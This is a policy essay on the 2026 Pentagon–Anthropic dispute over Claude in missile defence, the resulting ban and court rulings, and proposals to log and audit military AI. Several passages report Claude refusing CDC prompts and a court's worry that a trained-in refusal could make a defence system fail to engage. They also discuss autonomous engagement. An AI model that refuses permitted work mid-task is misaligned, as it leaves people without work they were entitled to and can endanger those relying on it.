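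Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and AI work, asked whether the second ban would get in the way if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. The two sides disagree about how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered.

### Conflicting accounts of the answer

Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, added a defence official's account. Michael gave his own version to Pirate Wires (2026), and SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes another he gave on a podcast. He also submitted a declaration in the California court case.

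| Source | Date of the conversation | Threat | Anthropic's reported reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, from people familiar with the administration | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles heading for the United States | Contact Anthropic during the attack |
| Albergotti, from people familiar with Anthropic's view | Early December 2025 | The same | An offer to exempt missile defence from the ban |
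| The Philadelphia Inquirer, from a defence official | January 2026 | A nuclear intercontinental missile | Call us and we will work it out |
| Pirate Wires, from Michael | Not given | A hypersonic barrage, with 90 seconds to act | Perhaps an exception, but call each time |
| SecurityWeek, from Michael | Not given | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to respond | An exception |
| U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, from Michael's declaration | 4 December 2025 | Not given in the quoted passage | Call in real time to get an exception authorised |

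An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that Amodei wanted officials to ask permission "patently false". The spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract Anthropic proposed would have let the military use its models for missile defence and similar purposes.

The meeting most likely took place on 4 December. Michael gave that date in a court filing, and it fits Albergotti's report. But the passage the court quoted does not mention missiles, so it may describe another part of the talks. The official who placed the meeting in January may have got the month wrong, since the Inquirer notes that Albergotti's outlet, Semafor, had already reported the same meeting.

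The Pentagon and Anthropic both say that the company was willing to make an exception for missile defence, but they disagree about whether the military would have had to call Anthropic each time. Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account, but none of them appears to have done so publicly.

The draft contracts would be better evidence than anyone's memory. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and contract language from 4 December to 4 March. The government included earlier emails in its record for the California case, and the court admitted Michael's email of 4 March separately. If every draft exempted missile defence without requiring a call, Anthropic would be right about the contract, whatever Amodei said in the meeting.

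In May 2026, Michael told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic's terms prevented "directing interceptions", The Cipher Brief reported. His statement and the spokesman's could both be true, because Michael may have meant the terms already in force, while the spokesman was describing proposed ones.

Any duty to call Anthropic would have been only contractual. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that once the military has deployed Claude, the company cannot access it, see how the military uses it or enforce the usage policy. An officer who ignored the duty in an emergency would have broken a contract, but Claude would still have worked without the call. A refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model would be more serious, because it could stop the software in the middle of a task.

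### How the answer became evidence for a ban

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. According to Albergotti, Amodei repeated at the meeting that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

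Amodei rejected the ultimatum. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth formally designated the company a few days later under two laws.

Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. One reason he gave was that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to the 4 December meeting and the disputed remark about calling in real time. In its brief, Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

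Lin also pointed out that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic of this. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had denied it due process. By then, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It argued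 instead that the company might hide changes in a future version.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the manipulation need not be malicious, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified.

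Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage and that it did not fit an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

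Katsas's worry is the part of the ruling that matters most for missile defence, where a refusal could be as harmful as a missed detection. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the appeals court counted past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them.

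The military's version of Claude has different safeguards and does not change after delivery. Testers could run it on thousands of simulated attacks and count the refusals before anyone relied on it. No such results appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how likely the model is to fail to engage.

The appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of its systems and contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of early December 2026, no decision appears to be public. Neither court had to decide what Amodei had said about missiles, or whether software should fire interceptors by itself.

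The government has not applied the ban uniformly. In May, The Cipher Brief cited news reports that the White House chief of staff had overruled it for the National Security Agency. The agency's revised contract with Anthropic dropped the phrase "any lawful use" and restricted the processing of data on Americans.

### From detection to engagement

The dispute is a test case for the weaponisation objection, that software introduced to detect threats will end up directing weapons. Whether the objection holds depends largely on which steps the software performs and where a person can still stop it.

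| Step | What the software does | Where a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Picks out a heat source or radar echo | An operator accepts or rejects the alert |
| **Tracking** | Links detections into a path and predicts where it leads | Usually nowhere, though an operator can question an odd track |
| **Classification** | Identifies the object as a missile, aircraft, decoy or something harmless | Officers judge whether it is a threat |
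| **Choice of weapon** | Matches an interceptor to the object's path | A commander chooses, or approves a recommendation |
| **Engagement** | Fires and guides the interceptor | A person orders each shot, or switches on automatic fire beforehand |

A siren network needs only detection, tracking and classification. Michael told Pirate Wires that in missile defence AI might choose the weapon as well as tell a warhead from a decoy. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare applied mainly to engagement. But Michael says the terms he inherited also barred planning missile strikes and bombing, and such planning would usually include choosing a weapon.

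Errors in earlier steps can cause harm even when a person controls engagement. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 decided to fire after its computer had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

### Warning data already guides weapons

Early warning and weapons were closely connected long before this dispute. Hayes quotes SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, which says that the upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain warn of an attack on North America and also supply missile tracks to the missile defence system "for target engagement". The data include state vectors, which give a missile's position and velocity at a particular moment. A computer can use these to predict where an interceptor should meet the missile.

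Theatre warning has even broader uses. According to SI 534-16, it mainly serves passive defence, such as getting people into shelters. But it also supports "active defense" (shooting missiles down) and "attack operations", which in American military usage include strikes on launchers. The estimated launch point is very useful to a pilot trying to find a launcher, though it does little to help people take shelter. Ground stations in the region can also send warning data directly into Link 16, a network that military units use to share tactical information.

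Better detection makes the weapons in these systems more effective, so the weaponisation objection is accurate. It is a weaker argument for giving up the detection, because the same data also gives people time to take cover.

Shooting down missiles and striking launchers also endanger different people. A correct interception kills no crew because a missile has none, but a strike on a launcher will probably kill its operators. A government that wanted to keep a warning system defensive could withhold the system's data from the officers who plan strikes, but SI 534-16 provides for sharing it with them.

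### The 90-second argument

Michael's best case for automation is Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit. He told senators in May that one of these interceptors might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it separated into decoys and several warheads. On the podcast, he called an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against something attacking the United States.

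The timing mostly supports him. In Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, satellites detect a missile about one minute after launch, which would leave only 30 seconds. If newer satellites detected it after 30 seconds, the software could take another five, the limit in the Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 request. An interceptor 200 kilometres away, travelling at 5 kilometres a second, would then need 40 seconds to arrive. In the remaining 15 seconds, a person could press a button but would hardly have time to question the classification.

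Michael also told Pirate Wires that stationing people in space to do this work would be impractical. But operators could supervise interceptors from the ground, as satellite crews already do, so the obstacle to supervision is the lack of time.

The 90-second limit applies only to interceptions soon after launch. In Blair's timetable, the first Russian warheads land after about 27 minutes, so people would have several minutes to approve a later interception. By then the missile might have released decoys, which would make it harder for the interceptor to hit the right object. Planners therefore have to weigh human control against this difficulty.

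### Launches that are not attacks

Michael's claim of low risk assumes that the target is an attacking missile. That can be hard to know 90 seconds after launch, when the engine may still be burning and the final direction may be unclear. Satellite launch rockets also produce a bright plume. Ground radars would not yet have detected the object, so the system would have to fire on infrared evidence alone unless it had another type of sensor in space. The Space Force does not accept infrared evidence alone as unambiguous strategic warning.

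Supporters could reply that shooting down the wrong rocket is much less harmful than launching nuclear weapons by mistake, so weaker evidence should be enough. This is reasonable, but the rocket might have astronauts on board, or its owner might treat the interception as an act of war.

Suppose, using invented figures, that permanently armed interceptors observe 200 peaceful space launches and long-range missile tests a year, and the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 for an attack. On average, the system would fire at a peaceful rocket about once every five years. If commanders armed it for only ten days in each decade, during the worst crises, and the error rate stayed the same, it would do so about once every 1,800 years.

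In such a system, the main human decision would be when to arm the interceptors. Arming them only during crises would prevent most mistakes but leave the country without this protection against a surprise attack. Any remaining mistakes would also come when another government was most likely to misread them.

### Reliability and wider exceptions

Anthropic's main reply to Michael, made by Amodei, was that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could put troops and civilians at risk. This argument does not fit easily with the offer to allow automated missile defence, because Claude is no more accurate when its target is a missile. The offer makes sense if Anthropic believed that mistakes in missile defence would do less harm, or that letting missiles through would do more harm. To judge that, the Pentagon would still need to know how often Claude misclassifies objects.

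It is also unclear why anyone would use Claude for this task. Claude is a general-purpose language model, and a classifier trained on sensor data would probably be faster and easier to test. In his published remarks, Michael described what AI might do in Golden Dome but did not explain why a language model should do it.

Michael's account also shows how an exception for defence can widen. After Anthropic accepted the missile example, he asked about a laser that would automatically shoot down drones attacking a base at night, and the company accepted that too. He then argued that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years and needed permission for all lawful ones. By May, he was telling senators that he also wanted to use AI for battlefield management and weapons development.

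Michael takes this as proof that case-by-case exceptions are impractical. An opponent could cite the same sequence to argue that a request about incoming missiles may lead to permission for almost anything.

A contract could allow automatic fire only at uncrewed objects approaching a defended area, instead of listing many scenarios. This would permit fire at the missile and the drones but not at launchers. It would not protect an aircraft that the software had wrongly classified as a missile.

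### OpenAI's partnership with Anduril

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, had entered air defence in December 2024 through a partnership with the weapons company Anduril. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said the partnership would help military and intelligence operators make "faster, more accurate decisions", as Thompson reported for Airforce Technology. OpenAI said the work was limited to defence against uncrewed aircraft.

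The Washington Post reported at the time that some OpenAI employees had objected on an internal forum. They asked how the company could stop the military from using its technology against piloted aircraft or in other ways. Managers replied that the work was for defensive systems that would save American lives.

OpenAI's military work became broader. By March 2026, the company had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms, according to SecurityWeek. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since the Pentagon had just cut ties with his company.

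The case shows that a limit on one project need not restrict what a company agrees to later. But the 2026 agreement is separate from the work with Anduril, so it does not prove that anyone extended the drone defences to other targets. There appears to be no public measure of how well OpenAI's technology performs in those defences.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

The annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, limits who can make decisions in missile defence. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) described the bill shortly before it passed. Section 1654 treats targeting, launch authorisation and engagement as an "inherently governmental function" that only federal employees or the armed forces can perform. It also bars the Pentagon from paying a company for interceptions through a subscription. Toh connects this to proposals by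 SpaceX and other companies to own parts of Golden Dome and license their use to the government.

The section is relevant to Michael's complaint about Anthropic. If calling the company had meant asking permission to fire, the arrangement would have conflicted with this rule, because an Anthropic employee cannot authorise an engagement.

It is less clear how far the section limits automation. Software is neither a federal employee nor a member of the armed forces, so on a literal reading it could not decide to engage, which would rule out an interceptor that fired by itself. But the section is mainly about contractors, and the Pentagon could argue that an officer makes the decision by switching on automatic fire. The decision might then come days before the launch and cover targets that nobody had yet seen.

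Section 1061 of the act concerns Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If the Pentagon waives the directive, it must now tell the congressional defence committees which weapons are involved, why it granted the waiver and how long the waiver should last. Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating". If the Pentagon relaxed it, fewer weapons would need a waiver, so Congress would receive fewer of these reports.

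## American proposals to log and audit military AI

Members of Congress can learn from waiver reports which autonomous weapons the Pentagon has exempted from its own policy, but they would need an audit log to learn what a system detected on a particular night or what its operators did. The 2026 defence act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a research organisation. Many aim to speed up adoption, and one requires a standard framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses. In June 2026, members of both chambers proposed also requiring records of what those models do in service.

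### Three texts from June 2026

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's stand-alone bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would have the Secretary of Defense designate some uses of AI as "high-consequence". The military could not use these in real operations until an official ranked no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed in writing that they met eight requirements. One is "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" good enough for oversight and investigations. Others include realistic testing, a written account of known failure modes, and fallback procedures. Much of this would also be evidence in a safety case, but the official would not have to publish an argument that the evidence was sufficient.

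The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next annual defence act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), contains different rules. The systems it covers would have to record "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for review after an engagement. The Pentagon would also run a central repository of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting.

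"Decision logic" is easy to record for software that follows written rules, but a neural network has no such rules to record. The best substitute is probably to keep the exact version of the model and its input data, so that engineers can rerun it and study the result.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the committee's text to a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted it, so keeping these records has support in both parties. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

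The third text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would create a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in any AI system that the Pentagon develops, tests, buys or operates. The House Armed Services Committee had already listed the programme in a subcommittee's draft. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report problems in good faith without being punished. Investigators would get timely access to relevant logs, but the programme would not require anyone to create them. Another section would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and related AI, including "appropriate requirements for auditability", and would leave the Pentagon to decide which requirements are appropriate.

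| | Gillibrand's bill | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main requirement** | Working logs before deployment | Records of targeting, and a repository of incidents | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| **Uses clearly covered** | Nuclear targeting and launch, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, some cyber operations and domestic analysis | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting | Any AI system in the department |
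| **Software that only warns** | Only if the Secretary designates it | No | Yes, if something goes wrong |
| **What Congress receives** | Notice before first deployment, and an annual briefing | An annual report until 2037 | Annual reports from 2027 to 2031 |

The House programme and Gillibrand's logging rule would work best together, because investigators can do little about a near miss without a record of it, and they need to know about the near miss to find the relevant part of the log.

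Gillibrand introduced her bill on 2 June, and both committees reported theirs on 15 June. The wording may have changed since then, because each chamber can amend its own defence bill and the two must agree on a single text before the president can sign it. The previous year's act became law only in December.

### Whether a missile-warning system would need a log

Gillibrand's bill defines a high-consequence application as one that the Secretary designates, "including any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications". Missile warning is usually considered part of that system, so the definition seems to cover it. But the only nuclear category that the bill requires the Secretary to designate is AI used to select targets or to carry out a launch or detonation, which does not include a filter that removes false tracks.

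A final category lets the Secretary add anything that poses a material risk of death, "strategic surprise" or "major mission failure", among other harms. A missed missile attack would involve all three, so the Secretary would have good grounds to designate warning software, but the list does not clearly require him to. A lawyer could argue that the definition makes designation compulsory for every nuclear use. If Congress wants designation to be compulsory for missile warning, adding it to the mandatory list would be safer.

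Under the present wording, AI that processes theatre warning data to help pilots find missile launchers would arguably support lethal targeting and so need a log. But software that warns only of an attack on the United States might not need one, even though its output could inform a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Senate committee's bill is clearer. Its rules apply to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that helps validate, acquire or engage a target in lethal targeting, and it expressly excludes everything else. These rules would not require records for a system that only warns. An AI system that processed radar tracks for interceptors is harder to classify, because it would help engage a target, but the target would be an uncrewed missile.

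The committee also made an exception to the duty to keep targeting records. It covers weapons that fire automatically, under an operator's supervision, to stop urgent or very large attacks, provided they select "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. A missile battery set to fire by itself at incoming missiles would probably qualify. The exception does not mention the incident repository, so on a literal reading the battery's operators might have to report that it had shot down a friendly aircraft, even though they had not been required to keep the data that would explain why.

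The House bill covers early warning most clearly. Its definition of an incident includes cases where AI seriously degrades a mission's performance or could foreseeably have caused significant harm, even if it did not. The false alarm of 3 June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines, would easily have met this definition if AI had caused it. One of the many false tracks that operators dismiss every day probably would not. A missed detection could also count, but only if someone discovered it.

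### What warning crews already record

Missile-warning crews already have some logging to build on. Hayes quotes a passage of SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, that describes how the warning system's communications processor tracks messages and keeps a journal of them. The system sends data about each event along more than one route so that at least one copy is more likely to arrive. The main peacetime route is fast but less likely to survive an attack than the slower backup. When the fast copy has arrived, the processor discards the slow one so that nobody mistakes one missile for two.

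When a system receives two copies of a message and discards one, the audit log should keep both, because a difference between them would be a clue to a fault. In June 1980, command posts received reports of different numbers of missiles, and the discrepancy helped investigators find the faulty circuit.

The instruction also distinguishes four kinds of reporting error:

- **False report:** a report of an event that did not happen.
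- **Missed event:** a real event that nobody reported.
- **Double release:** two reports of the same event.
- **Mistyped event:** a report of a real event that gives the wrong type of missile.

These categories are useful because the errors have different remedies. Engineers might correct a mistyped event by retraining a classifier, whereas a double release is more likely to come from the message software or from an operator who pressed a button twice. Sorting errors this way would also show whether an update that reduced false reports had increased missed events.

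The four categories describe reports, so they do not fully cover how people and AI work together. Reviewers would also want to count correct alerts that an officer rejected and false alerts that an officer accepted at first but corrected before reporting. In the second case the final report would be right, and the journal of messages might contain no sign of the error.

### A sample log for one alert

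None of the three proposals sets out what a log entry should contain. The following invented example records a false alarm in a strategic warning system that uses AI to score heat sources and sends an alert when the score is above 0.95.

| Time (UTC) | What the log records |
|---|---|
| 03:12:04 | **Sensor data:** Satellite A detects a heat source. The log stores its original images from one minute before to ten minutes after. Satellite B is working and views the same area, but detects nothing. |
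| 03:12:09 | **Model and score:** Version 4.2 of the classifier, installed 11 days earlier, gives the track 0.97. |
| 03:12:10 | **Display:** The main screen reads "probable launch, 0.97". Satellite B's result is on a second screen that the officer has to open. The log stores a copy of both. |
| 03:12:19 | **Operator action:** The duty officer opens the alert. |
| 03:12:46 | **Operator action:** The officer opens satellite B's result. |
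| 03:14:50 | **Decision:** The officer reports no confidence that a missile threatens North America. A voice recording gives the reason: only one satellite detects the source, and it is not moving. |
| 03:25:00 | **Radar:** A search of the area where a missile should be finds no object. |
| Nine days later | **Finding:** Analysts identify sunlight reflected from high cloud and classify the alert as a false report. Version 4.1, run on the same images, scores the track 0.71. |
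| At each step | **Protection:** The system numbers the entry and seals it with a code that depends on its contents and on the entry before it. |

The officer made the right decision in under three minutes, so a record that contained only the final report would give reviewers no reason to look further. With the full log, they could identify two problems. First, the update may have made the classifier more prone to false alarms from sunlight, since the old version would not have raised the alarm. One case does not prove this, but engineers could test it by running both versions on every track stored since the update. Second, the best evidence against a launch was on a second screen, which this officer took 36 seconds to open and another might not have opened at all.

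Copies of the screens are necessary because the data in a computer can differ from what an officer sees. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had the ship's radar data but could not recover what its senior officers had done at their displays. A complete copy of a screen shows only what an officer could have seen. The voice recording helps establish what the officer noticed and why they acted, although people do not always know their own reasons.

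To reveal missed detections, the system would also have to store the tracks that scored below 0.95. Analysts could then compare them with launches they learned about in other ways, such as from another country's announcement of a test.

The code in the last row is called a hash. Software calculates it from the contents of the entry and the hash of the previous entry. If someone later changed entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash would change, and so would every hash after it. A person in control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to an outside office. A falsified log would not match the hashes held there. Hashes protect an entry only after the system has written it, so if a faulty sensor supplied wrong data, the log would preserve that data.

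The House bill would require "tamper-resistant, immutable, and time-stamped records" for a pilot programme to trace titanium, cobalt and other materials. Its section on AI incidents sets no such standard for logs, though a similar one could easily be added.

### Storage, delay and secrecy

Storage is the weakest of the practical objections. The software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September 2026 would normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes a minute. A year of that data would total 10 to 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. An hour at the maximum rate of 5 gigabytes a minute would add 0.3 terabytes. Original satellite images take more room. A sensor with four million pixels that recorded two bytes per pixel every ten seconds would produce about 25 terabytes a year, and a real one could produce far more. If storing all the images became too expensive, the military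 could keep everything recorded around each detection and a random sample of the rest.

Gillibrand's bill requires a way of retaining records but sets no minimum period. For strategic warning, the period should probably be several decades, because a kind of false alarm that happens once a decade may be understood only when it happens again.

Logging could also cause delay if it gave officers more to do, so they should not have to fill in forms during the first few minutes of a possible attack. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him in 1983 for not writing up the duty log. A computer can record screens, button presses and speech automatically, and the officer can add an explanation afterwards. The recorder should be separate from the warning system and only receive copies of its data, so that a full disk or software fault in the recorder could not delay an alert.

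Rules about what happens after an incident could cause a more serious delay. If an incident required a department-wide response, the House bill would make the Pentagon confirm that any planned fixes were in place "before continued operational use". That is sensible for most software, but the country cannot switch off missile warning while engineers repair a classifier. Crews would have to return to an older version, or work without the classifier and sort many more false tracks by hand. The Pentagon would need to decide in advance which was safer.

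The strongest objection to logging is the need for secrecy. An enemy could use a complete log to plan an attack, because it would show where the alarm threshold is set, which sensors were out of service and what kinds of launch receive low scores. An enemy who could alter the log might do as much damage by misleading engineers into changing a classifier that was working well.

These dangers are a reason to divide the log and guard it closely. The military could store scores and thresholds separately from the record of officers' actions, so that a thief would have to break into two systems to get both. It could also keep another copy offline. The House bill would test a similar arrangement, isolated backups that nobody can change, on at least three of the Pentagon's most important systems. The outside office that received the hashes would not need to see any secret data, because nobody can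 recover an entry's contents from its hash.

A log adds a risk of theft, but the military already has to protect most of the information in it because the warning system itself contains the thresholds and the sensor data.

### Logs that nobody independent reads

A log that satisfies the law may still be useless if only the people responsible for the system read it. All three proposals would leave most of the reading to the Pentagon. Under Gillibrand's bill, Congress would not routinely receive logs. It would receive a summary of the tests and a description of the safeguards at least 15 days before the first deployment of a new category of AI, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances. Under the Senate committee's bill, the Pentagon would share lessons from the incident repository internally. Under the House version, a Pentagon official would receive the reports, and Congress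 would receive totals and trends.

If the number of reported incidents doubled, the software might have become worse, or people might have become more willing to report. A reader could tell which had happened only by looking at individual cases.

The Senate committee's bill would give the Pentagon's office for operational testing the job of ensuring that AI weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill would also repeal the requirement for GAO to review missile defence acquisition programmes, though GAO could presumably still investigate if Congress asked it to.

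An independent inspector could check a random sample of alerts instead of all of them. If the display left out important evidence in 2% of alerts, an inspector who studied 150 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). A small team with security clearances could do this every year. The inspector would have to choose the sample, because officials might leave out embarrassing alerts.

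There is a precedent for publishing some of the results. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, two senators investigated the warning system and released the number of conferences officers had held to evaluate possible threats. Those figures did not reveal the system's thresholds or blind spots. Congress could ask for the same figures today, along with the number of times AI has caused or prevented a conference.

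### The school in Minab

A strike in Iran shows why access to the records matters. In the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

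Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His uncertainty is consistent with Anthropic's statement in court that it cannot see how the military uses Claude.

If the developer cannot see what happened and the military does not say, outsiders cannot tell whether the software contributed to the deaths. A good log could settle much of this by showing whether Claude had processed any information about the school, how old that information was, what the software recommended, whether a warning appeared on anyone's screen, and who approved the strike. It would be especially useful to know how long a person had spent on this target, because the average was one target every 86 seconds, though several teams may have been working at once. Maven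 chooses targets and does not warn of attacks, but the same questions could arise about a warning system.

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep a company from watching its operations, so Amodei's ignorance is not necessarily a fault in the arrangement. But a developer that never learns of a mistake cannot correct it. Gillibrand's bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and newly discovered vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. Its reporting rules do not require the Pentagon to tell the developer when a model has failed in use.

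One solution would be to give different people different parts of the record. The developer could receive the model's version, its output and its input with secret details removed, but only after an incident. An investigator from outside the chain of command would need the whole log, including the names of those who approved the strike. The congressional defence committees could see the investigator's full report. The public should at least learn whether AI was used, whether it contributed to the error and what has changed since, because this information wouldn't help an enemy much.

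The proposals differ in how they would treat a case like Minab. Both Senate texts would require records, because they cover AI that supports lethal targeting. Under the House bill, such a strike could be a reportable incident, but the annual report to Congress would have to describe individual incidents only if they killed or injured American service members. A strike that killed 120 Iranian children might therefore be counted in the total without being described. The House committee has addressed this strike separately, in a section that calls for a report on the investigation of civilian harm at Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, which appears to be the school in Minab. A general rule would need only a small change to the bill, requiring the annual report to also describe incidents that kill civilians.
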